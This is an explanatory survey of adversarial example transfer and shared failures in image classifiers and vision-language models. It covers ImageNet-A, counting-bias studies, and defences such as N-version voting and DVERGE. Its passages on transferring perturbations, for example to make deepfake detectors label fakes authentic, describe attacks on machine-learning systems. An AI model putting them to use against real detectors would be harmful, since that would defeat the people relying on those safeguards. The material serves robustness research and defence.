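Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea of alignment into a formula that applies to nonlinear models as long as the perturbation is small. For a perturbation of length ε,

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε × (length of the victim's gradient) × (cosine between the two models' gradients).

In the linear example, every gradient had length 1, so only the cosine mattered. Here the length of the victim's gradient matters too, because a model whose loss rises steeply is easier to fool with a perturbation from any source. The source's stability also matters, although the formula leaves it out. If retraining the source on similar data would noticeably change its loss, a perturbation made with it may exploit peculiarities that no other model has.

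Demontis and colleagues tested this on models that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 digits for the source and victim models. Transferred attacks came closer to the success of direct attacks when the models' gradients were better aligned. Complex models, which training leaves free to fit the data closely, were easier to fool than simpler models of the same type but less effective as sources. Simple sources worked almost as well when trained on only a fifth of their data. An attacker may therefore not need a complex model or much data, at least for tasks this small.

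The type of alteration can matter as much as the type of model. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool on handwritten digits. In one tree, a pixel value above 0.002 counted as evidence of an 8, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 fooled the tree. Random forests were much harder to fool when detecting malicious Android apps, because the attacker could change only a few features of each app, and those changes were unlikely to affect every tree.

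The designers of a system with several models have every model's gradient, so they can measure gradient alignment without running any attacks, unlike outside attackers, who lack the victim's gradient. A low average cosine between the gradients would be encouraging, but by the √k calculation, someone who knows all the models might still be able to attack them jointly.

These explanations are compatible. Gradient alignment is the immediate condition for transfer, and shared features are one reason gradients might align. But Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, state that there is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist at all. They propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. The features then interfere slightly with one another. If 100 features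 each overlap a certain feature by 0.05, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.2, their separate effects of 0.01 on that feature add up to 1.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made the networks easier to fool, and that training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. These experiments concern the vulnerability of individual networks. For an attack to transfer, separately trained networks would also have to arrange their features in similar ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines whether correlations in the data shape that arrangement.

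### Recent measurements on image classifiers

Many older experiments compared models that differed in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. To avoid this, Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, which label a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They trained one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated pictures. They then used each detector in turn to alter 2,000 manipulated pictures, changing no pixel by more than 8 out of 255, and tried to make every other detector label them authentic.

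The average success rate was 7.21% with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and 19.52% with CW-EOT, which looks for perturbations that still work after slight rotations, shifts and added noise. These rates count only pictures that the victim model had labelled correctly before they were altered.

Similar models were much more likely to share a weakness. Under AutoAttack, the attack's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when the source and victim models had exactly the same network design than in otherwise comparable pairs. Under CW-EOT, the largest differences came from shared pretraining (21 points) and shared training data (19 points). Varying only the network design would therefore have addressed the most important similarity for AutoAttack but not for CW-EOT.

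Averages over all sources also understate what a persistent attacker can do. Mamede and colleagues also ran a test that excluded every source that had the victim's network design or was trained on all of the victim's manipulated pictures. They counted an attack on a picture as successful if any remaining source worked with either method. The average success rate by this measure was 64.48%. This is an upper estimate for this collection, because it assumes that the attacker can try 60 or 80 altered versions of each picture and needs only one to succeed. A website that limits uploads would make such an attack harder.

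The 64% also measures success against one detector at a time. A different version of the picture may succeed against each detector, so the result doesn't show how often a single version would defeat several of them. But if sixty tries were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. That the figure is only 64% suggests that the successes are concentrated on certain pictures or detectors, much as joint failures on ordinary inputs are concentrated on the difficult ones.

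Training models to resist attacks can create a shared weakness. In adversarial training, the leading defence, a model learns from perturbed pictures with their correct labels. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs this way and selected some of them, along with their standard versions, as sources and victims. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 out of 255. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the altered pictures, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

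| Source | Standard victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

These figures include errors that the victims would have made anyway, so the safest comparison is within a column, where the victims are the same. Adversarially trained victims correctly classified 48% of pictures altered to fool standard models, but only 13% of those altered to fool other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads models to rely on similar robust features. This would fit the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because models that stop using non-robust features have fewer features left to rely on and may share more of them.

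*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports stronger transfer among adversarially trained classifiers, even between different network designs. It found only weak transfer outside that group, whereas Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained source models also produced more effective attacks against standard models. The choice of attack may explain part of the disagreement, because the 2026 paper used ordinary PGD, which isn't designed for transfer, while Awad and colleagues chose a method that transfers well between different designs. Both results mean that giving every model in a system the same defence can make their remaining weaknesses more similar.

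Some perturbations transfer because they contain almost no information about any particular model. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) altered pictures with a filter of nine numbers, which changes each pixel according to its immediate neighbours. They adjusted the numbers to mislead a classifier and then applied the same filter to every picture. Filters of this size changed 30% to 80% of the labels, depending on the network, and transferred well between networks. The three networks date from 2014 to 2016, and the rate counts any changed label, even if the original was wrong. Warnecke and Rieck think that such a small filter can hardly encode the peculiarities of one model, so it has to exploit something that the networks share, such as their sensitivity to edges.

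### Where transfer fails

Results for models that process both images and text are less consistent. *MAA* (2025) reports that existing image perturbations were far less effective against other vision-language models than against the ones used to make them, and proposes a method to improve transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes earlier work in which image attacks on some vision-language models had little or no effect on others.

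*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that current vision-language models remain vulnerable to altered images. Its attack uses only the vision encoder, the component that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. The paper leaves transfer between different designs to future work. If two products contain the same encoder, an image altered using it could plausibly affect both, even if their language models come from different companies. The same image would be less likely to affect both products if their encoders were different.

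Failed transfer is limited evidence of safety, since it shows only that particular perturbations from particular source models did not work. The deepfake detectors would have looked fairly safe to a tester who tried AutoAttack with one unrelated source model. The most informative tests of a redundant system use several source models, including some that resemble the system's own, and count how often one altered input defeats enough models to make the whole system fail.

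## Unaltered inputs and changed surroundings that many models misread

Classifiers also fail on photographs that nobody has tampered with. If separately built classifiers fail on the same photographs, a system can lose its redundancy even without an attacker. Researchers can find such photographs by collecting the ones that one classifier gets wrong and testing other classifiers on them.

### Collecting a classifier's mistakes

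In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used this method to build two collections of real, unedited photographs. Both start from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers, whose most common version has 1,000 object classes. They chose ResNet-50 as their reference model because it was so widely used.

The first collection, ImageNet-A, shows objects that belong to ImageNet classes. They built it in five steps:

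1. They picked 200 of the 1,000 classes, so that any confusion between them would be a glaring mistake. Taking a Persian cat for a candle is glaring, whereas mixing up two similar breeds of terrier is not.
2. They downloaded photographs of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on the labels and tags that users had added.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. If either version labelled any crop correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph.
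4. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, because some, such as Persian cat and lynx, were very common.
5. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs for dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80. The finished collection has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimate that the students label about 90% of them correctly.

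The second collection, ImageNet-O, contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. A classifier has no correct label for these objects, so the best it can do is report low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues took a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, removed the standard 1,000, and kept photographs that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those 1,000. They then selected 2,000 clear photographs by hand. Some show objects similar to a standard class, such as *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the standard class triceratops.

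### Results on models outside the selection

The table shows some of the classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. None of them was used in the selection, although one has the same design as the reference model. The last column measures how well a classifier's confidence separates the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-O from ordinary ImageNet pictures. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random confidence would score about 16.7%.

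| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Score on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 15.4% |
| VGG16 | 2.6% | 16.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes right. Guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%.

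When accuracy is this low, the averages alone prove that the models fail together. VGG16 and DenseNet-121 are right on 2.6% and 2.2% of the pictures, so at least one of them is right on 4.8% at most. They therefore both fail on at least 95%. In general, for two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

P(both fail) ≥ 1 − (a₁ + a₂).

Even the two best classifiers in the table, Res2Net-152 and DeiT-base, must fail together on at least 49% of the images in ImageNet-A. The true figure depends on how much their correct answers overlap, and would be about 72% if DeiT-base were right on every image that Res2Net-152 gets right.

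The accuracies do not show whether the classifiers give the same wrong label. In one example, a classifier labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. If several classifiers gave labels this varied for one picture, a vote among them might produce no majority, and a car could at least detect that.

### Snow, shovels and other shared cues

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures for patterns in classifiers' errors. The classifiers seemed to rely too heavily on colour and texture. They also associated classes with common backgrounds, such as shovels with snow, nails with wood and hummingbirds with hummingbird feeders. Some applied a class too broadly, labelling tricycles as bicycles or digital clocks as calculators.

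Shared training data would explain why models with different designs make such mistakes. If shovels often appear with snow in the training pictures, any classifier can reduce its training error by treating snow as evidence of a shovel. It may then label a snowy picture as containing a shovel when there is none. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from looking at pictures and at heatmaps of the regions that influenced the classifier.

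Experiments with the training data give it some support. A ResNet-50 first trained on 14 million pictures, about ten times as many as in standard ImageNet, reached 11.4% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary version. One first trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, reached only 1.6%, but it also trained on standard ImageNet afterwards, so it could have picked up the same misleading cues there.

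Other attempts to correct the errors helped little. Adversarial training lowered accuracy to 1.7%. The best method of varying the training pictures, which pastes part of one picture into another, raised it to 7.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, but it scored below 2% on the rest. If most of the errors came from a few simple cues, we might expect this training to have helped more.

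### Does the selection exaggerate the weakness?

ImageNet-A includes only pictures that two ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. Those two classifiers therefore score zero by construction, which isn't evidence that other classifiers share their errors.

The scores of other classifiers are more informative. If a tester keeps only the photographs that one classifier mislabels, a second classifier's failure rate on them is how often it fails when the first one does. A designer needs to know this conditional failure rate before using the second classifier as a backup for the first.

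A strict filter makes this figure less representative. In the earlier example with 1% hard signs, classifiers from one population fail on 1.8% of signs. If one classifier misreads a sign, a second misreads it with probability 36%. If two have already misread it, the chance for a third is

E[θ³] / E[θ²] = 0.00512 / 0.00650, or about 79%.

A sign that two classifiers both misread is almost certainly a hard one. If a tester keeps only such signs, a third classifier will do very badly on them, even though it is right on 98% of ordinary signs. The ImageNet-A filter was stricter, since both versions of ResNet-50 had to fail on all ten crops, though failures on crops of the same picture are far from independent.

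ImageNet-A does not measure how often a camera would record such pictures. The students kept fewer than one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues could have selected hundreds more with more time, so the share of suitable pictures was higher, but nobody measured it.

Selection could also be unfair to models that resemble the reference model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four sets of questions, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about everyday reasoning. With each model in turn as the filter, they trained many weak classifiers on that model's numerical representations of the questions, removed the questions that enough of these classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process. Then they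 tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

Filtering with a stronger model generally made the questions harder for every model, which suggests that questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, not far above chance.

But almost every model also fell in the rankings, often by several places, when the test had been filtered using that same model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions that people had written to fool a particular model. On two rounds of questions aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most models scored close to chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. The researchers therefore advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that was used to build it.

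In two of the sets in their study, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less often on the questions that survived the filter. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer recorded, so what looks like a shared weakness may be models giving a reasonable answer. This is less of a concern for ImageNet-A because graduate students checked the pictures. The students' estimated accuracy was 90%, so ambiguous pictures can only partly explain model scores of 2%.

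Similarity to ResNet-50 does not seem to explain the ImageNet-A results either. AlexNet and VGG16 have quite different designs from ResNet-50 and score about as badly as a newly trained copy of it, although they are also weaker classifiers in general. Res2Net-152 is a modified ResNet, yet it scores much better than most of the others. DeiT-base does not use convolutions, the basic operation of all the other networks in the table, and it still gets more than 70% of the pictures wrong. Filtering also does not guarantee that models will share errors, since Hendrycks and colleagues mention a set of text questions on which BERT's errors did not reliably carry over to a weaker language model.

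However, the classifiers in the table learned from the same standard ImageNet pictures. Although they had no role in the selection process, they were less independent of the reference model than two companies' products might be of each other.

### A shared weakness need not last

DeiT-base scored 28% and ResNet-50 scored 2%, although both were trained on the same basic image collection, so the difference must come from DeiT-base's design and training method. The weakness was therefore partly specific to a generation of classifiers, and later designs reduced it. These scores date from 2021 at the latest, and current models may do much better.

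Progress on a fixed collection can also give a false sense of security. ImageNet-A contains pictures that ResNet-50, a classifier design from 2015, got wrong. Later models may get these pictures right but share new mistakes on pictures that ResNet-50 would have classified correctly, or on tasks that it could not attempt. Researchers have to test current models on new inputs to find these mistakes.

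### Familiar objects with one altered detail

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about pictures, and learn from huge amounts of text as well as images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this knowledge interferes with their answers when a familiar object has an unfamiliar detail. The study covered five models from three companies: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

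In one of the seven tasks, the models had to count an animal's legs. An AI model listed 100 well-known animals, and an image generator drew each one and then added a leg. People rejected poor or unclear pictures, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The question was neutral: "How many legs does this animal have?" The other tasks used images such as a four-striped Adidas logo, flags with an extra or missing star, chessboards with an extra row, and optical illusions altered so that the usual answer is wrong.

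All five models recognised the unmodified subjects and answered every question about them correctly. On the seven tasks with altered images, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of all answers matched what prior knowledge or, in one task, the surrounding pattern would suggest. The average would be lower without the illusions, because their questions were yes-or-no and guessing would be right half the time.

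On questions about animal legs, the five models averaged 2.12% accuracy, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. The models' separate accuracies were 0%, 0%, 0.18%, 0.92% and 9.52%. These add up to 10.6%, so all five models were wrong on at least 89% of the questions.

Because the models agreed so often, a majority vote would also have given the usual, wrong number of legs on at least about 87% of questions. The usual number made up about 92% of all their answers, so the five models together gave an average of about 0.39 other answers per question. The usual number would have lost its majority only if at least three of the five models gave another answer, which can have happened on at most 13% of questions (0.39 ÷ 3). A system that checks for disagreement would rarely have found much.

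The objection to ImageNet-A does not apply in the same form to the pictures Vo and colleagues used, because they did not select them for the errors models made. But they chose alterations that contradict common knowledge, and five-legged dogs are hardly ever seen in ordinary use. The results show how models respond to such inputs but don't measure how often the inputs occur.

The models seem to fail because of how they use visual information. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The encoder's output therefore contained enough information to tell the animals apart, but the complete model did not use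 it. Vo and colleagues ran this test on only one model, so the larger commercial models may fail for other reasons.

If the explanation holds more widely, models fail together on these inputs because they share knowledge that nearly every developer wants a model to have. Knowing that dogs have four legs, for example, helps with almost any picture of a dog. Using different companies' models offers little protection against an error that follows from a fact they have all learned.

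Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, probably because it left fewer cues to the familiar subject. Asking the models to double-check their answers added less than three percentage points. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025), however, reports that directing two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Kimi-VL, to specific areas of the picture could remove the bias. Vo and colleagues found no significant gain from asking models to locate the parts before counting them, so the benefit may depend on the model or the wording.

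Newer models still make these errors. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of generated pictures. One picture in each pair shows a subject with the usual number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears, and the other shows it with a different number, such as four. Most of the numbers are small, so errors are unlikely to come from difficulty with counting itself.

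| | Usual number | Altered number |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The usual number made up 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given about 33%. When the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, the usual number still made up about 74% of errors. The rise from 17% to 49.5% isn't reliable evidence of progress over two years, or even one, because the two studies used different pictures and tasks.

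The 16 models' average accuracy would be near 50% whether they all failed on the same half of the pictures or each failed on a different half. Differences between categories suggest that their failures overlapped a good deal. Accuracy averaged 20% on pictures of insects and similar creatures, and 82% on pictures of housing. If two models with these accuracies failed independently within each category, they would both fail on 64% of the insect pictures but only 3% of the housing ones.

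Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models wrongly gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with between 22% and 36% of those with parts added. If several models were used to inspect products for missing components, they might all report that a faulty product is complete.

It is unclear whether larger models have less of this problem. In two model families, Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions tended to be more biased. Alzahrani and colleagues found that accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in every open family except Gemma-3. They also turned on reasoning mode in four models, which added only 3.8 percentage points to accuracy.

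### Shifts that nobody selected

All of these tests use inputs chosen because models might find them hard. Outside the laboratory, inputs often change simply because a system moves to a new place or the season changes.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, with one point per model, the points often lie close to a line, so a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy after the shift. They found this pattern in satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and new versions of standard image tests, among others. It held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

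A developer who needs a single model can choose the one that does best on familiar data, because it will probably also do best after the inputs shift. But if a system uses two models with different designs and the same accuracy on familiar data, both will tend to lose about the same amount of accuracy after the shift, so neither can be expected to stay accurate while the other fails.

The correlation was weaker for some of the artificial changes in CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures with added effects such as noise and blur, and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. In such cases, two models that seem equally good before the shift may perform quite differently after it. Miller and colleagues propose a simple mathematical model in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way the data's features vary together.

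Models that all lose accuracy together may still fail on different inputs. Suppose a shift raises the error rate of each of three classifiers from 5% to 40%. The table shows four ways the new errors could be distributed across the inputs.

| How the errors fall | Any given pair both fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail on 10% of inputs, and exactly one fails on each of the rest | 10% | 10% |
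| Independently | 16% | 35% |
| On exactly the same inputs | 40% | 40% |
| Exactly two fail on 60% of inputs, and none on the rest | 20% | 60% |

All four cases would put the three classifiers at the same point on the graph, yet a majority vote greatly reduces the error rate in the first case and increases it in the last. Some overlap in errors is likely, since a few inputs in the new surroundings will probably be hard for all three classifiers. To measure that overlap, testers need each classifier's result on each input. Average accuracy is enough only when it is extremely low, as on ImageNet-A or the five-legged animals.

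### Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

Hospitals use prediction models to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in many hospitals at about the same time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and during the pandemic.

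When several hospitals run the same model, a new disease can make all the copies less accurate at once. But no patient loses the protection of a second model, because each copy assesses different patients and the copies never backed one another up. A joint failure in the sense used so far would require two models to misjudge the same patient.

A rise in alerts also doesn't prove that a model has failed. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined 431,017 hospital stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Among patients who tested positive for COVID-19, 28.2% had sepsis associated with the virus, while 7.1% of all hospital stays involved presumed bacterial sepsis. Many of the additional alerts for COVID-19 patients could therefore have been correct.

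Suppose a model raises an alert for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. On a ward where 7% of patients have sepsis, it would raise an alert for 13.5% of all patients. The table shows two changes, each of which would raise this figure to about 24%.

| | Patients with sepsis | False alerts among the others | Patients with an alert | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
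| Before | 7% | 10% | 13.5% | 31% |
| More sepsis | 28% | 10% | 24% | 70% |
| More false alerts | 7% | 21% | 24% | 18% |

In the second row, the model behaves as before, and its alerts are more often right because more patients are ill. The hospital may still struggle if it has too few nurses to respond, but that is a failure of the hospital's operations. In the third row, the model itself has become less reliable. A hospital that only counts alerts could not tell the two situations apart, and would have to check which patients actually had sepsis.

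## What different models, different sensors and disagreement alarms can prevent

Engineers can try to prevent joint failures by giving a system different models or different inputs. They can also compare the models' outputs and treat disagreement as a warning. Each defence works against only some causes. For example, a second network design may cope better with a misleading background, but it can't read a sign that snow hides from the camera.

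### Different models that vote on traffic signs

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested a system much like the three-classifier car. They trained three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same collection of German traffic signs and combined their outputs in several ways. A majority vote counts the label each network picks. A soft vote adds up the networks' probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest total. A weighted soft vote first multiplies each network's probabilities by a weight.

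Each network's weight depends on how dangerous its mistakes are. Gao and colleagues gave ten points to any confusion that could cause a serious accident, such as reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 80", one point to minor confusions and none to harmless ones. A network's risk score is its average number of points per picture, and its weight is inversely proportional to that score. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

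The table shows results on about 6,300 pictures before and after a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 0.03.

| | Right, unaltered | Severe errors, unaltered | Right, altered | Severe errors, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 33 | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 20 | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 16 | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 16 | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 14 | 62.20% | 48 |

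The choice of attack made a large difference. A single-step attack with the same ε lowered the weighted soft vote's accuracy only from 98.35% to 98.15%, so testing with that attack alone would have made the system seem almost immune.

Under PGD, the majority vote and the weighted soft vote were each wrong on about 38% of pictures, but the soft vote made far fewer severe errors. Part of the difference may be that when all three networks disagreed, the majority vote used the label from AlexNet, which makes the most severe errors. A car that slowed down in such cases would avoid acting on that label.

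Gao and colleagues compare the voting system with AlexNet alone, which makes the benefit look large. EfficientNetB0 is a fairer comparison, and its accuracy on the altered pictures can be estimated from another voting rule they tested. That rule adds up the weights behind each label, so a network with more than half of the total weight decides every vote. On unaltered pictures, the rule's results match EfficientNetB0's exactly. On the altered pictures, the rule was right 60.74% of the time and made 62 severe errors. If EfficientNetB0 still decided every vote, these are also its own results, and the weighted soft vote was only 1.5 percentage points more accurate.

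EfficientNetB0 scored lower, 55.47%, in its own test. This suggests that the researchers tested it on different altered pictures, perhaps ones made with EfficientNetB0 itself. They do not specify which network they used to attack the voting system. Raising ε to 0.05 lowered AlexNet's accuracy by another five points but the weighted soft vote's by only 0.03 points. Larger changes should normally make an attack on the whole system more effective. The 62% therefore probably measures resistance to transferred perturbations, and an attacker who targeted all three networks at once might do more damage.

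### Choosing models that share few errors

Accuracy after a vote depends on the voting rule as well as the models. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures that do not require a voting rule. The measures apply to object detectors, which mark and label every object in a picture. A detector errs if it misses a real object or reports one that isn't there.

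For each picture, Nagao and Machida take all the real objects and false detections, and calculate the share on which every detector errs. The coverage of errors, Cov_OD, is 1 minus the average of this share over all pictures. The certainty of accurate prediction, Cer_OD, is 1 minus the average share on which at least one detector errs. No voting rule can do better than Cov_OD, because voting cannot correct an error that all the detectors make.

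An experiment in a driving simulator compared two ways of adding redundancy. One system ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on pictures from up to five cameras. The other ran up to five different detectors on the picture from the central camera.

| Number of cameras or detectors | Cameras: all err | Cameras: at least one errs | Detectors: all err | Detectors: at least one errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
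| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 23.3% | 9.6% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.1% | 6.8% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 31.3% | 4.4% | 37.2% |

Adding one different detector reduced shared errors about as much as adding four cameras. Detectors with quite different designs also shared fewer errors. RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD were all wrong on the same 5.4% of objects, compared with 13.1% for three versions of YOLO.

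Even the best pair, FCOS and SSD, erred together at least 1.8 times as often as it would if errors were independent. Both detectors erred on 7.1% of objects, and at least one erred on 32.2%. These shares add up to 39.3%, which is also the sum of the two detectors' error rates. If errors were independent, the share of objects on which both erred would be the product of those rates. Two rates with that sum have a product of at most 3.9% (0.1965²). For YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, the same calculation gives at least 4.1 times.

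Combining detectors that share few errors does not guarantee a better output, because the voting rule must still select the right detections. FCOS and SSD had the best coverage of any pair, but their combined output scored at most 0.551 on mean average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. The best combination in the series of up to five detectors scored 0.609.

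Nagao and Machida suggest choosing a third detector that has a low Cer_OD with each of the other two, since its correct detections are likely to differ from theirs. This advice needs some caution because a detector can also lower Cer_OD by making many errors. The study did not include attacks or real photographs.

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 network designs by how readily attacks transfer between them. Changing the design made networks differ more than changing the starting random numbers or the training settings. *TREND* (2020) uses transfer to choose models for an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, and reports that pairs with low transfer make the ensemble more robust.

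### Training models to have different weaknesses

Designers can also train the members of an ensemble together so that they respond differently to an attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which encourages models to agree on the correct label but divide the remaining probability differently. For example, three models might each give "stop" 90%, while one puts the other 10% on "give way", another on "no entry" and the last on "speed limit 45". If an attack then makes "stop" less likely, the models should switch to different wrong labels.

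ADP treats each model's probabilities for the wrong labels as a vector, scales it to length 1 and calculates the squared volume that the vectors span. The result is 1 if the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are the same. Training rewards a larger volume. It also rewards some uncertainty in the ensemble's output, because otherwise the models would become fully certain of the correct label and have no probability left to divide among the wrong labels.

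ADP aims to make models give different answers where they would otherwise share a wrong one, so that the car could detect the disagreement. The models may still all be wrong, and the method cannot help when there is only one possible wrong label.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) instead trains models to have gradients that point in different directions, aiming to reduce the number of perturbations that fool several models at once. However, Yang, Zhang and colleagues report in *DVERGE* (2020) that ensembles trained with either ADP or this method remained highly vulnerable. They argue that neither method's measure of diversity corresponds closely to the weaknesses that the models share.

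DVERGE works on those weaknesses more directly:

1. It takes a picture of, say, a dog and alters it slightly until one of the models represents it internally much as it represents a picture of a cat. The picture still looks like a dog to people.
2. It trains the other models to label the altered picture "dog", so they learn not to rely on the features that misled the first model.
3. It repeats this with each model in turn, so that every model learns to resist perturbations that fool the others.

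Unlike adversarial training, this approach lets a model keep fragile features, as long as the other models use different ones. Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of small networks on CIFAR-10. They report that attacks hardly transferred between members, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell little, and adding members made the ensemble more resistant to transferred attacks.

A later method, TRS, also trains models to have gradients that point in different directions, but it penalizes a model whose loss changes steeply near an input as well. The earlier formula showed that transfer depends on both the direction and the length of the gradients.

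An attacker who knows all the models can add up their losses and calculate a single perturbation that raises the total, without relying on transfer. For linear models, the √k result showed that such an attack is only moderately harder even when the models' weaknesses are completely unrelated. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that reducing transfer is not enough, and that an ensemble cannot withstand such attacks unless its members can withstand direct ones. Yang and colleagues likewise suggest combining DVERGE with adversarial training when the attacker has full access.

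Diversity training is therefore most useful against attackers who have to guess which models a system uses. Its benefit for unaltered inputs is less clear. If no training picture shows a snowy sign, making the models respond differently to small perturbations does not train any of them to recognize one.

### Does robustness make models more alike?

Adversarial training strengthens individual models, but it may also make them share more weaknesses. *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022), by Haydn Jones and colleagues, found that networks with different designs became more similar as they became more robust.

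The researchers compared networks using inverted images. To make one, they altered a picture, such as one of a dog, until a network represented it internally in nearly the same way as another picture, such as one of a fish. The altered picture gains the fish features that the network uses, but not those it ignores. If a second network also represents the altered picture like the fish, the two networks probably rely on similar features. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also found, with a different method, that adversarially trained networks of different designs tend to ignore the same changes to a picture.

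A later paper, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), gives a more mixed result. It confirmed that robust networks trained on standard ImageNet have more similar internal representations. But for ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, only one of its four similarity measures rose significantly with robustness. Robust networks also agreed less often on the labels of ordinary pictures.

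Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the internal representation into a label. When they trained new final layers for the robust networks, those networks agreed with one another more than even the standard networks did. Two networks can therefore represent a picture in much the same way and still label it differently.

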